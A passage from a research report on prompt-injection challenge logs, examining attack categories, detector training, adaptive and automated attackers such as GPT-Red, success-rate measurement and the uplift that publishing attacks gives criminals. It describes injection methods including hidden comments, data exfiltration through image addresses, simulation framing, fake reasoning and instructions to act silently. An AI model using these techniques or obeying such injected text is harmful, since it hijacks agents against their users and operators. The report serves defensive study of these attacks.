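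| Structural spoofing | Imitates a trusted format, such as a system message | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Obfuscation | Disguises the wording, for example in code or another language | 5% | 69% | 1 |
| Social engineering | Gives a reason to comply, such as urgency | 29% | 67% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | Puts the model in a game, a simulation or a new role | 14% | 4% | 2 |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the answer | 8% | 12% | 2 |

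Attacks by people who had to get past a working defence used obfuscation, imitation of trusted formats and social engineering far more often than the attacks in the benchmarks. Correcting the labels with the human sample lowers the rate of obfuscation in LLMail-Inject to 63% and of social engineering to 59%, but both remain well above the benchmark rates.

The percentages for the LLMail-Inject sample lean towards attacks that at least partly worked. Damianakis and Psounis drew the sample from a part of the log that contains every main-phase submission that triggered the email tool, but only about half of all main-phase submissions in their copy of the data. The benchmarks also differ from the contest in their tasks and models, so the gaps cannot all be attributed to attackers adapting to defences.

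The Arena provides a rough check because its organisers asked model vendors to switch off their filters. Participants encoded or hid their text in only about 9% of attempts. This category is narrower than obfuscation in PIAtlas, but the large difference in rates is consistent with people disguising their text mainly when a filter will screen it.

The Arena also shows why one contest is not enough. Its most widely successful family of attacks told the model that it was in a simulation. This is scenario framing, which was rare in the LLMail-Inject sample and absent from four benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences for agents: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn. A developer who relied on those four benchmarks would have had no warning of this attack.

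### Do challenge attacks resemble real ones?

Participants try what the rules reward. In LLMail-Inject, a task lost 15% of its value each time another team solved it. Once ten teams had solved a task, even the first earned less than a quarter of what a sole solver would have. This drew teams towards hard tasks, where most attempts fail, whereas a criminal would normally prefer an easy target. Participants also learned after each email which stages it had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. Someone attacking a real company would rarely get such feedback, and hundreds of suspicious emails might alert the victim.

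Scoring rules also affect what participants write in their attacks. In 44% of the Arena's attempts, participants told the agent to act silently or hide what it had done. That figure is a poor estimate of how often criminals give such instructions, because the contest required concealment.

Tensor Trust's organisers restricted attacks on lower-ranked players, in some cases by banning vowels, after they noticed leading players reusing attacks on weak accounts. Some successful attacks in the log are in binary code, which has no vowels. Players may have chosen it to satisfy the rule rather than because it confused the model.

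None of the thirteen disclosed incidents, all from outside the challenges, needed more than three of the six classes, and only one relied on obfuscation, or two if a documented variant counts. In this respect the incidents are closer to the benchmarks than to LLMail-Inject. But thirteen cases are very few, and most involve systems connected to tools. Security researchers found all of them, so they may not show how criminals attack real products.

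In many of the incidents, the clever part was how attackers got instructions in or data out. They placed ordinary instructions in comments that human reviewers could not see, or sent data out through the address of an image. Most challenges give every participant the same place to insert an attack, so their logs contain little evidence about these methods.

Real attackers may also have less need for elaborate wording. When Toyer and colleagues looked for real applications to attack in 2023, they could usually override an application's instructions with little effort, without the game's sophisticated strategies. Applications have changed since then, but a log from a difficult contest will still overrepresent methods that an attacker needs only against a strong defence.

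Evidence about attacks in the wild is beginning to appear. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses, and a Google study that measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures measure how common injections are but don't show which methods they use. Comparing methods would require labelling the web injections with the same six classes as the challenge attacks, which Damianakis and Psounis have not done.

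## Do published attacks lead to better defences?

Developers can use logged attacks to train a detector that screens incoming text, to train the model itself to ignore injected instructions, or to test an existing defence. Published logs have clearly helped with testing, because outside researchers have used them to find weaknesses in defences that looked strong. There is less evidence that training on published logs produces better defences, and the best-known improvement did not depend on publication.

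### Training a detector

A detector is a program that reads a text and estimates how likely it is to be an attack. To train one, researchers label attacks from a log as malicious, add harmless texts, and convert each text into numbers, for example by counting its words. The program learns which patterns go with which label. The researchers then choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a useful test measures both recall (the share of attacks caught) and the rate of false alarms.

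Shaheer and colleagues trained detectors on HackAPrompt submissions, with sentences from Wikipedia articles as the harmless examples. They replaced the contest's target word, "PWNED", with random strings so that the detectors could not rely on it. Their best detector made 187 errors on 40,086 test texts. But most of the attacks were commands, so a detector could do well by learning to tell commands from encyclopedia sentences, and it might then block a customer who types "please translate this letter". The researchers also acknowledge that the attacks may cover only eight types, because the players were attacking only eight kinds of prompt.

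*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts can inflate results. Fomin collected 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, including Gandalf, Mosscap and LLMail-Inject, and trained detectors on a language model's internal activity as it read each text. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. The detectors scored 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of their training. Another program identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector can learn to recognise the source instead of the attack.

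Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, found a larger drop with LLMail-Inject. They trained a program to predict from an email's text whether it would get past the contest's defences. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 was 0.82 when they randomly split the combined emails from the contest's two phases into training and test sets, but 0.46 when they trained on the first phase and tested on the second. Some of this drop may be because the organisers changed the defences between phases, so the same email could have a different outcome.

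The test on BIPIA, a separate collection of indirect injections, avoids that problem. A detector trained only on LLMail-Inject had an AUC of 0.57 there, barely better than guessing. Adding LLMail-Inject to BIPIA's own training data raised the F1 score on BIPIA from 0.74 to 0.77, so the log helped a little when combined with data from the setting the researchers wanted to protect.

However, the combined detector raised false alarms on 65.2% of the test texts from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". When Hashmi and colleagues added NotInject examples to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.6%, but F1 on BIPIA also fell, to 0.73. Training a detector therefore requires harmless messages that resemble attacks, and attack logs contain few of them. Organisers could make their logs more useful by publishing a set of such messages alongside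 the attacks.

### Which detectors caught the logged attacks?

After the email assistant challenge, *LLMail-Inject* replayed attacks against all its detectors. It used only emails that had made the model call the email tool, whether or not a detector had flagged them during the contest. There were 25,323 of these from the first phase and 3,688 from the second.

| Detector | Recall, phase one | Recall, phase two |
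|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Judging model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifiers did worst, probably because many of the attacks read like ordinary work emails. The judging model did far better, but it costs more to run. It also missed about 150 attacks from the first phase and 130 from the second, and an attacker who finds one of these can send it to many people. None of the detectors raised a false alarm on the harmless emails that the organisers invented. Real office emails are more varied and full of genuine instructions, so the false-alarm rate could be higher.

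Replaying attacks can also show whether two defences miss the same ones, which can help developers choose defences that complement each other. The original text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 together caught 89% of the first-phase attacks, far more than either caught alone. In *Gandalf the Red*, Lakera resubmitted the last prompt of each session to three defences, and only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three.

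Lakera also used the Gandalf data to test a rule that ends a session after three flagged prompts. Combined with the game's strongest defence, the rule blocked 75% of the attacks that had got past all the individual defences. It would also lock out some honest users, and might achieve little if an attacker can start a new session. The test relied on the log's failed attempts and session codes.

### What changed in LLMail-Inject's second phase?

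The second phase, in March and April 2025, is the best-documented case of organisers using a log to strengthen a defence. They built a blocklist from the first phase's attacks. They then used software to paraphrase the attacks and set a similarity threshold for each sentence, so that the blocklist would also catch reworded copies.

The share of attack submissions that fully succeeded then fell from 0.81% to 0.34%, by Hashmi and colleagues' count. In the first phase, 17% of the teams that tried the leak task against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences active solved it. No team beat that combination in the second phase, but that phase did not include the leak task.

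The blocklist was one of several changes. The organisers also updated the text classifier, gave TaskTracker newer models, rewrote the judging model's instructions, added warnings to the assistant's own instructions and removed special tokens from the emails. The second phase lasted five weeks instead of eight and attracted 110 new teams, compared with 292 teams in the first. *LLMail-Inject* therefore warns against crediting the lower success rate to any one change.

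Easier attacks are an unlikely explanation, because the original text classifier caught a smaller share of the second-phase attacks than of the first-phase ones. The defences probably improved, and the blocklist may have contributed. But the organisers already had the log and could have built the blocklist without publishing any attacks.

### Does training on more attacks make a model safer?

Training the model itself is harder than training a detector, because an agent still has to do its job. An assistant that refuses to open any suspicious email is safe from injections but not very useful. Developers therefore place each attack in a simulated task and train the model to finish the user's task while ignoring the attacker's instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when the same task contained no attack. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the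 task many times and earns a reward only when it completes the user's request without obeying the injection.

*LLMail-Inject* suggests using its data for this kind of training but does not test the idea. The closest evidence comes from machine-written attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, compared two programs that learn to write attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each program attacked two small open-weight models on 560 simulated tasks. The researchers saved every attack that worked, then trained copies of the models on each program's collection.

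The researchers tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training. One method used prepared texts. The other two kept revising their attacks in response to the model, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the number of tasks in which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the model.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
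|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (4,282 attacks) | 19 of 40 (7,132 attacks) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (1,671 attacks) | 11 of 40 (1,783 attacks) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (1,671 attacks) | 8 of 40 (1,783 attacks) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (4,282 attacks) | 5 of 40 (7,132 attacks) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is large. The others amount to one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections were almost the same size. The study is a good counterexample to the idea that more attacks always make a model safer, but weak evidence that larger collections usually do worse.

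He and colleagues think diversity is the explanation. A program rewarded only for success tends to find one trick that works, such as telling the model that the user's task is already complete, and repeat it in different words. A model trained on thousands of versions of that claim may learn to resist little else.

To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent and condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model graded how well these strategies explained attacks from an unfamiliar set, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 as its collection grew, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. The researchers then built their own attack program, which earned extra reward for strategies missing from its collection and reached a score of about 0.60. Models trained on its attacks were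 the hardest to hijack in all four set-ups. With reinforcement learning, for example, attackers hijacked Qwen3-4B in 8 of 40 tasks.

These results support the diversity explanation but do not prove it. The new collection for Qwen3-4B was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks, so diversity was not the only difference. The team measured coverage with unfamiliar attacks from one of the three methods in the final test, which makes the link between coverage and safety less surprising.

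Separate evidence suggests that automated attackers produce less varied attacks as they learn. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three training runs in which the average difference in meaning between attacks with the same goal fell by 35% to 40%.

The exact figures do not apply to human logs, because hundreds of people do not learn the way one program does. The warning against judging a training set by its number of rows still applies, because people also reuse their best ideas, as the participant behind the Arena's largest attack family did. A log of 200,000 texts could therefore contain far fewer strategies.

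The attacks in LLMail-Inject seem varied. When the organisers sorted them into 500 groups by wording, each of the 20 largest groups had only 1,000 to 3,000 of the 208,095 texts. But He and colleagues distrust wording as a measure of variety, since one strategy can appear in very different words. The contest also had essentially one goal, to make an assistant send an email, so a model trained on its log might still follow an injected instruction to delete a file.

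A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on human-written attacks and another on the same number of machine-written attacks, then test both against new attack methods. Until someone does this, the case for training models on human logs is plausible but rests mostly on indirect evidence.

### Can a fixed set of attacks test a defence?

The easiest way to test a finished defence is to replay logged attacks against it and count how many work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a good result means little, because a determined attacker will study the defence and keep revising an attack until it works.

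The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. One of its methods was an automated search, in which a program writes several attacks, sends them to the defended model, scores the responses, and rewrites the most promising attacks for the next round. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

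AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, while the automated search succeeded 96% of the time. The search also got past three of the four tested detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

This objection applies to human logs too. Participants in LLMail-Inject adapted their emails to the contest's defences, so replaying those emails against a new defence doesn't show how it would perform against attackers who adapt to it. A good score is even weaker evidence if developers have trained on the emails.

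Still, a fixed test can expose a weak defence with little effort. Meta SecAlign did well on older benchmarks, but when the LLMail-Inject organisers replayed their log against it, without rewriting any emails, 32% of the attacks worked. A developer who ran this replay early could have learned that the defence needed more work without paying experts or running hundreds of queries per task.

A failure on old attacks is therefore more informative than a pass. *TRACER* (2026), which describes another way of training models against injections, presents its results only as evidence of robustness to known attacks or close variants, and recommends adding other safeguards.

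Adaptive tests can also mislead, because their strength depends on the attacker and the budget. He and colleagues used a small model to write their adaptive attacks, and hijacked an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign in at most 5 of 40 tasks. Nasr and colleagues found a 96% attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, although the versions and tasks may not match. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget. Reports that a defence survived adaptive attacks should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had.

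Training on a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness as testing on one. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only if it kept generating new attacks against the improving model. *SecPO* (2026) applies this approach to prompt injection, using 240 trials to find the best injection against the current version of the model. It also saves the resulting attacks so that developers can train other models on them, but for those models the attacks are again a fixed list.

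### Do automated attackers make human logs less necessary?

An automated attacker can supply fresh attacks at every step of a model's training, which a contest cannot do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a language model built for this purpose. OpenAI trained it through self-play, alongside several defending models that learned at the same time. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making the defenders fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting while completing their original tasks.

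OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

Nasr and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The models, defences and attackers were all different, so the two results do not measure the rate of progress. OpenAI does not report in its post how many people took part or how many attempts each side made. If GPT-Red made far more attempts, that explains part of its lead, though the ability to make many attempts is also useful to a developer looking for weaknesses before release.

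OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which it had only prompted to act as an attacker. Both attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens, so its special training had added to a general model's ability to attack. In another trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

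OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had also discovered attacks that insert fake reasoning. These could work 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this class of attack novel, but participants in the Arena had also used fake reasoning in late 2025, so people and machines can evidently arrive at similar methods.

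Human logs are now less important as training data for a company with its own attacker model like GPT-Red. OpenAI says that human exercises cannot produce the volume and diversity of attacks that training requires. Most other researchers cannot use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent misuse. They can build smaller attackers from open-weight models, as He and colleagues did, but these attackers may still settle on a narrow range of strategies.

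OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier programs for prompt injection were designed for success and efficiency, not explicitly for diversity. OpenAI says that self-play pushes GPT-Red towards more diverse attacks, but its post gives no measure of their diversity.

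Logs of human attacks can help an automated attacker use a wider range of techniques. The LLMail-Inject organisers had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families of techniques and write 500 new attacks based on them. Without any revision, 90 of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The organisers did not compare these with attacks written without the log, so how much the log helped is unknown.

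Attacks by people also help test a model that has learned mainly from one automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely fails against GPT-Red, but it could still be vulnerable to methods that GPT-Red never tries. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red teaming. A public log lets outside researchers look for these vulnerabilities too, as long as the model has not already been trained on it.

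## Can other researchers reproduce results from the logs?

Reproducing a challenge's results can mean recomputing a published figure from the attack log, rerunning the recorded attacks on the same system, or repeating the whole challenge with new people. In the imaginary village library, a researcher could recount the successful emails to check the organisers' arithmetic. They could also send Team 27's email to the assistant again to see whether it works reliably, or invite the next village to attack the assistant to see how much the findings depended on who took part.

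| Material | Recomputing | Rerunning | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on every attempt, including failures | Yes | For comparison | For comparison |
| Attack texts | To find duplicates | Yes | No |
| The model's original outputs | To check the verdicts | For comparison | No |
| System prompts, emails and other task material | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defence code and settings | No | Yes | Yes |
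| Exact model version and sampling settings, which control how random its replies are | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge | To check the verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Rules, prizes and feedback to participants | No | No | Yes |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that researchers often cannot correct a flawed success rate afterwards without a very detailed log. The team had to run new experiments for its own paper because existing data was not detailed enough.

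### Which success rate?

The attack success rate is simple to calculate:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attempts

The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes, which were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 judged submissions. If participants had left out half of their submissions, all failures, the second rate would have doubled to 25.6%, even though the models behaved the same.

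Anyone can repeat this division, but outsiders cannot check the totals because the organisers have not published the failed attempts. Outsiders can count the successes and failures in LLMail-Inject themselves from its raw log.

Even a correct ASR depends on how participants spend their time. The organisers of LLMail-Inject therefore also used the team success rate, calculated separately for each task:

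TSR = teams that solved the task ÷ teams that attempted it

Suppose four teams each send 10 emails to an assistant, and two of the teams succeed once. The table shows three ways the contest could continue.

| What happens next | Successes | Emails | ASR | TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops | 2 | 40 | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| A successful team sends 60 variations of its winning email, and half work | 32 | 100 | 32% | 2 of 4 |
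| An unsuccessful team sends 100 more emails, and all fail | 2 | 140 | 1.4% | 2 of 4 |

The assistant is equally well defended in all three cases, but the ASR ranges from 1.4% to 32%. The TSR stays at 50% because it counts each team once. It would rise to 75% if the persistent team's last email worked, so a longer contest can produce a higher TSR. Teams also choose which tasks to attempt, so the organisers checked the TSR by recalculating it using only teams that had solved several tasks. *LLMail-Inject* reports that this gave a similar ranking of the defences.

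*Gandalf the Red* uses a related measure, the share of attackers who never find a way past the defence. Both measures require a reliable way to tell attackers apart. The b3 log contains 13,920 player sessions from 947 users. A player who cleared the browser's cache or changed device started a new session, so counting each session as a person would give the wrong rate.

The number of tries also matters when researchers compare attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. Huang's method had 392 chances to succeed with each harmful request, and the rival had one. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

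Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone could go by sending 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a setting that made the replies very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on this model, though with a different judge. Researchers can compare methods after the same number of tries if the log keeps every try in order.

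### Do successful attacks work a second time?

Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 successful attacks in the Arena's benchmark, including each attack on the model it had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% worked again, about the same as on less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large share of the recorded successes may therefore fail when rerun.

Chance is one reason a successful attack may fail when rerun. A language model usually picks each word at random, choosing likelier words more often, so the same attack can get different replies. Some of the successes in a log will therefore be lucky. Suppose participants write 50 attacks that always work and 1,000 that work 5% of the time, and try each one once. The contest would record about 100 successes, half of them lucky. On a rerun, all 50 reliable attacks would work again, along with two or three of the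 others, for a rerun rate of about 52%. The log would also contain about 950 failed attacks that were just as likely to work as the lucky ones.

Arena participants could add to this effect by repeating an attack until they got a lucky reply and only then asking for a verdict.

A rerun rate of 50% could also come from 100 attacks that each work half the time. Telling this apart from the first case requires rerunning each attack several times. An attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, while one that works 5% of the time has a 77% chance.

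Exact repeats of an attack help to show how reliable it is, so removing duplicates from a log can destroy this evidence. The Arena's figures leave out exact repeats, but LLMail-Inject's raw log keeps repeated emails.

LLMail-Inject also shows that organisers cannot always remove randomness from a model's replies. Its organisers set a random seed, a number that should make a model repeat the same choices, but Phi-3's replies still varied. Making the model always choose the most likely word would have removed most of the randomness, but it sometimes caused Phi-3 to repeat the same words over and over.

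Bazinska and colleagues run each attack in the b3 benchmark five times and average the scores. With 21 attacks on each of 30 combinations of application and defence level, this makes 3,150 runs for each model. They estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded scores and recalculates the model's average each time. The middle 95% of those averages form the reported interval.

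This interval covers only the chance variation in the model's replies, because the program resamples each attack's scores but keeps the same attacks. Attacks by other players might have given a result outside the interval. Bazinska and colleagues tested part of this problem by selecting different attacks from their log. Most of the ranking stayed the same, and the strength of the attacks made the largest difference.

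### What if the judge is wrong?

A rerun can also fail because the language model acting as judge gives the same message a different score. An attack in the Arena needed a score above 7, so a message that scores 8 the first time and 7 the second changes from a success to a failure. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the judge again on the original outputs, but they would need access to those outputs.

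Consistent errors are harder to notice, because a recount from the success flags will reproduce them exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable and a judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, yet the models get success rates of 46% and 60%. The following counts produce those rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
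| Real successes that the judge recognised | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counted as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes for both models, but it misses more successes for Model A and counts more failures as successes for Model B. Researchers would need people to check a sample of outputs from each model separately to find this error, because an overall accuracy figure of 80% doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the judge makes for each model.

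Fixed scoring rules make results easier to recompute. The b3 team avoided language-model judges in its game because players might have attacked the judge instead of the application. Most of the game's scoring rules compare the words in the output with an expected answer or a list. But one rule uses an OpenAI model to measure how closely the output resembles a description of Winnie-the-Pooh, so the scoring still partly depends on a company's service.

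### What if a model or defence is no longer available?

Companies update and retire their models, sometimes without telling researchers. *Gandalf the Red* gives dated names for its three OpenAI models, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. A researcher therefore knows which version to use, but can rerun the attacks only while OpenAI offers it.

The b3 paper lists dated versions for most OpenAI and Anthropic models, but its list also includes "gemini-2.5-pro" and "grok-3-latest", names that may later point to different versions. Open-weight models such as Phi-3 are safer because anyone who has kept a copy can still run them. When a closed model is withdrawn, the log may be the only remaining record of how it responded, so the original outputs are especially valuable.

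Rerunning the Arena's attacks on the same model can still test a different system, because the model's ordinary service may include filters that the organisers had asked vendors to switch off. If those filters block the attacks, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model itself has become safer.

LLMail-Inject could not release Microsoft's text classifier, but it published the classifier's output for every submission. Anyone can use them to recompute the TSR, the classifier's recall, and the share of attacks it caught in combination with other defences. A researcher with a new detector can also look for attacks that it catches but Microsoft's classifier missed.

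The recorded outputs do not show how the classifier would treat a new email, or an old one with a few words changed. Outsiders cannot use them to develop an adaptive attack or measure false alarms on their own mail. The main phase combined four email set-ups, two models and five defence settings into 40 tasks. The classifier was active in two of those settings, alone and alongside all the other defences, so outsiders cannot exactly rerun 16 of the tasks.

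The organisers included the classifier because it made the test realistic and because the open-weight alternatives raised more false alarms at the time. It was one of the weaker defences, so its absence matters less for the finding that the judging model was the hardest detector to beat. Even the defences they released in full may not last. The blocklist compares emails using a closed OpenAI model and would need recalibrating if that model disappeared.

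### Would new participants reach the same conclusions?

The organisers of LLMail-Inject changed the defences between its two phases and attracted new teams, so the second phase was not a true repeat of the first. Comparing the Arena with b3 is a looser check, because the two contests differed in tasks, scoring rules and recruitment.

Anthropic's Claude models were the hardest to break both on b3 and in the Arena. This agreement is stronger evidence than a narrow confidence interval from either contest. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on b3, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in the Arena attacks succeeded more often on Haiku (1.3%) than on Sonnet (1.0%). The Arena's organisers let Haiku reason before answering but turned this off for Sonnet, which may explain some of the difference.

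The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning made most models safer, and note that this contradicts the conclusion of the earlier Agent Red Teaming competition. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. This agrees with what Bazinska and colleagues found, but it comes from only one model.

Anyone repeating a contest could compare models more fairly by assigning players at random, as in Gandalf's research version. The Arena let participants choose a model but hid its name so that its reputation would not influence who attacked it.

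### Do old attacks work on newer models?

After the contest, the organisers of LLMail-Inject replayed its emails on four models that participants had not attacked.

| Model | Replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, set to high reasoning | 22.8% |

In the main phase of the contest, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. The replay figures are much higher, partly because in the replays the organisers counted an attack as successful if it made the model call a tool without permission. During the contest, the email also had to escape detection and make the model send the right message to the right address.

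The organisers do not say which part of the log they replayed. Only about 11% of main-phase submissions had made the original models call the email tool, so a rate of 58% across the whole log would be surprising. They probably replayed attacks from the roughly 29,000 in the log that had already triggered the tool. If so, the figures show how many of those attacks still work on another model, rather than how often a typical attempt would succeed.

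The results are also weaker evidence about ageing than they seem. *LLMail-Inject* describes all four models as newer than the contest, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before the contest began. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the organisers also labelled the emails as tool output, to help the models treat them as information instead of instructions. Still, the GPT-5 result shows that some old attacks remain useful for testing, because GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on older benchmarks for agents.

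Dziemian and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between generations. When they replayed the Arena's benchmark of 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage, because 344 of the attacks had been included only after breaking it. But even if all 344 worked on it again, about 37% of the other attacks must have worked too. At most about 18% of those other attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model did resist these attacks better.

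Models can also rank differently in a replay than in the contest that produced the attacks. In the Arena, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts. In the replay, they succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so results on them do not show how well the attacks would work on more recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon. The LLMail-Inject team tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, but with newly written attacks instead of the recorded ones.

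### Can a model learn the test?

Once a log is public, developers may train models on its attacks, either deliberately to improve the models' defences or by accident when they gather text from the web. A company that runs a filter can also block the published texts. Any of these can make the published attacks succeed less often without giving much protection against new ones.

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 published attacks. Its developer trains it on all 100, and failures fall to 5. On 100 unpublished attacks from the same contest, failures fall only from 40 to 35. Testing on the published attacks alone would make the model seem eight times safer than before.

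*Gandalf the Red* warns that model providers easily block many attacks from public benchmarks, which makes defences look better than they are. The b3 team withheld its strongest attacks partly because of a similar worry, but neither team shows that a particular model has learned its attacks.

An organiser could measure how much later models learn from published attacks by publishing a random half of the attacks and keeping the other half secret. A model that did much better on the published half would probably have learned from it. The b3 release doesn't suit this test because its hidden attacks are stronger than the public ones, so models would fail on them more often anyway.

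Held-out attacks have two drawbacks. Outsiders cannot rerun them themselves and can only ask the organiser to do it, as Gray Swan allows. Testing a closed model over the internet also sends the attacks to its developer, who may be able to store them.

Researchers who train their own defences on a public log can also get misleading results if similar attacks appear in both the training and test sets. If a team sent 15 variations of one email, a random split might put 12 in the training set and three in the test set. A detector could then catch those three because they resemble the 12 it was trained on. Putting all of a team's emails in the same set prevents this, unless other teams used the same idea. Training on LLMail-Inject's first phase and testing on its second is stricter, because a blocklist stopped participants from reusing earlier attacks. The organisers recommend splitting by team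 and by phase, which is possible because they published team codes and times. But neither split prevents a developer from training on the whole log.

New contests provide attacks that no existing model has been trained on. Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to hold the Arena every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. These changes make progress harder to measure, since a lower attack success rate could come from safer models, harder scenarios or less skilled participants. Organisers could include one unchanged model in every round as a reference. If attacks on that model succeeded half as often as before, the cause would be the scenarios or the participants, and a similar fall for newer models would not be evidence that they were safer.

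## How much does publication help attackers?

Attacker uplift is the extra harm that attackers can do with a release, compared with what they could have done without it. A simple estimate is:

uplift = attempts × (success chance with the release − success chance without it) × harm per success

Without the release, attackers' chance of success depends on everything else they can use, such as older public attacks, their own ideas and programs that write attacks.

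In an invented example, criminals send 1,000 emails to a shop's AI assistant, which can issue refunds, and each successful email costs the shop $50. The organiser of a challenge has two attacks from it and wants to know how much publishing each would add to the shop's losses.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success chance with the release | 60% | 10% |
| Success chance without it | 58% | 1% |
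| Extra successes in 1,000 attempts | 20 | 90 |
| Uplift | $1,000 | $4,500 |

Attack A works six times as often as attack B but adds less than a quarter as much harm, because criminals can already find something almost as good for free.

The formula assumes that publication doesn't change the number of attempts. If attack A were so easy to copy that it drew 200 more attempts from new attackers, the shop's losses would rise from $29,000 to $36,000, an uplift of $7,000. Publication can also reduce harm. If the shop used attack A to improve its assistant and the criminals' chance of success fell to 40%, the uplift would be negative.

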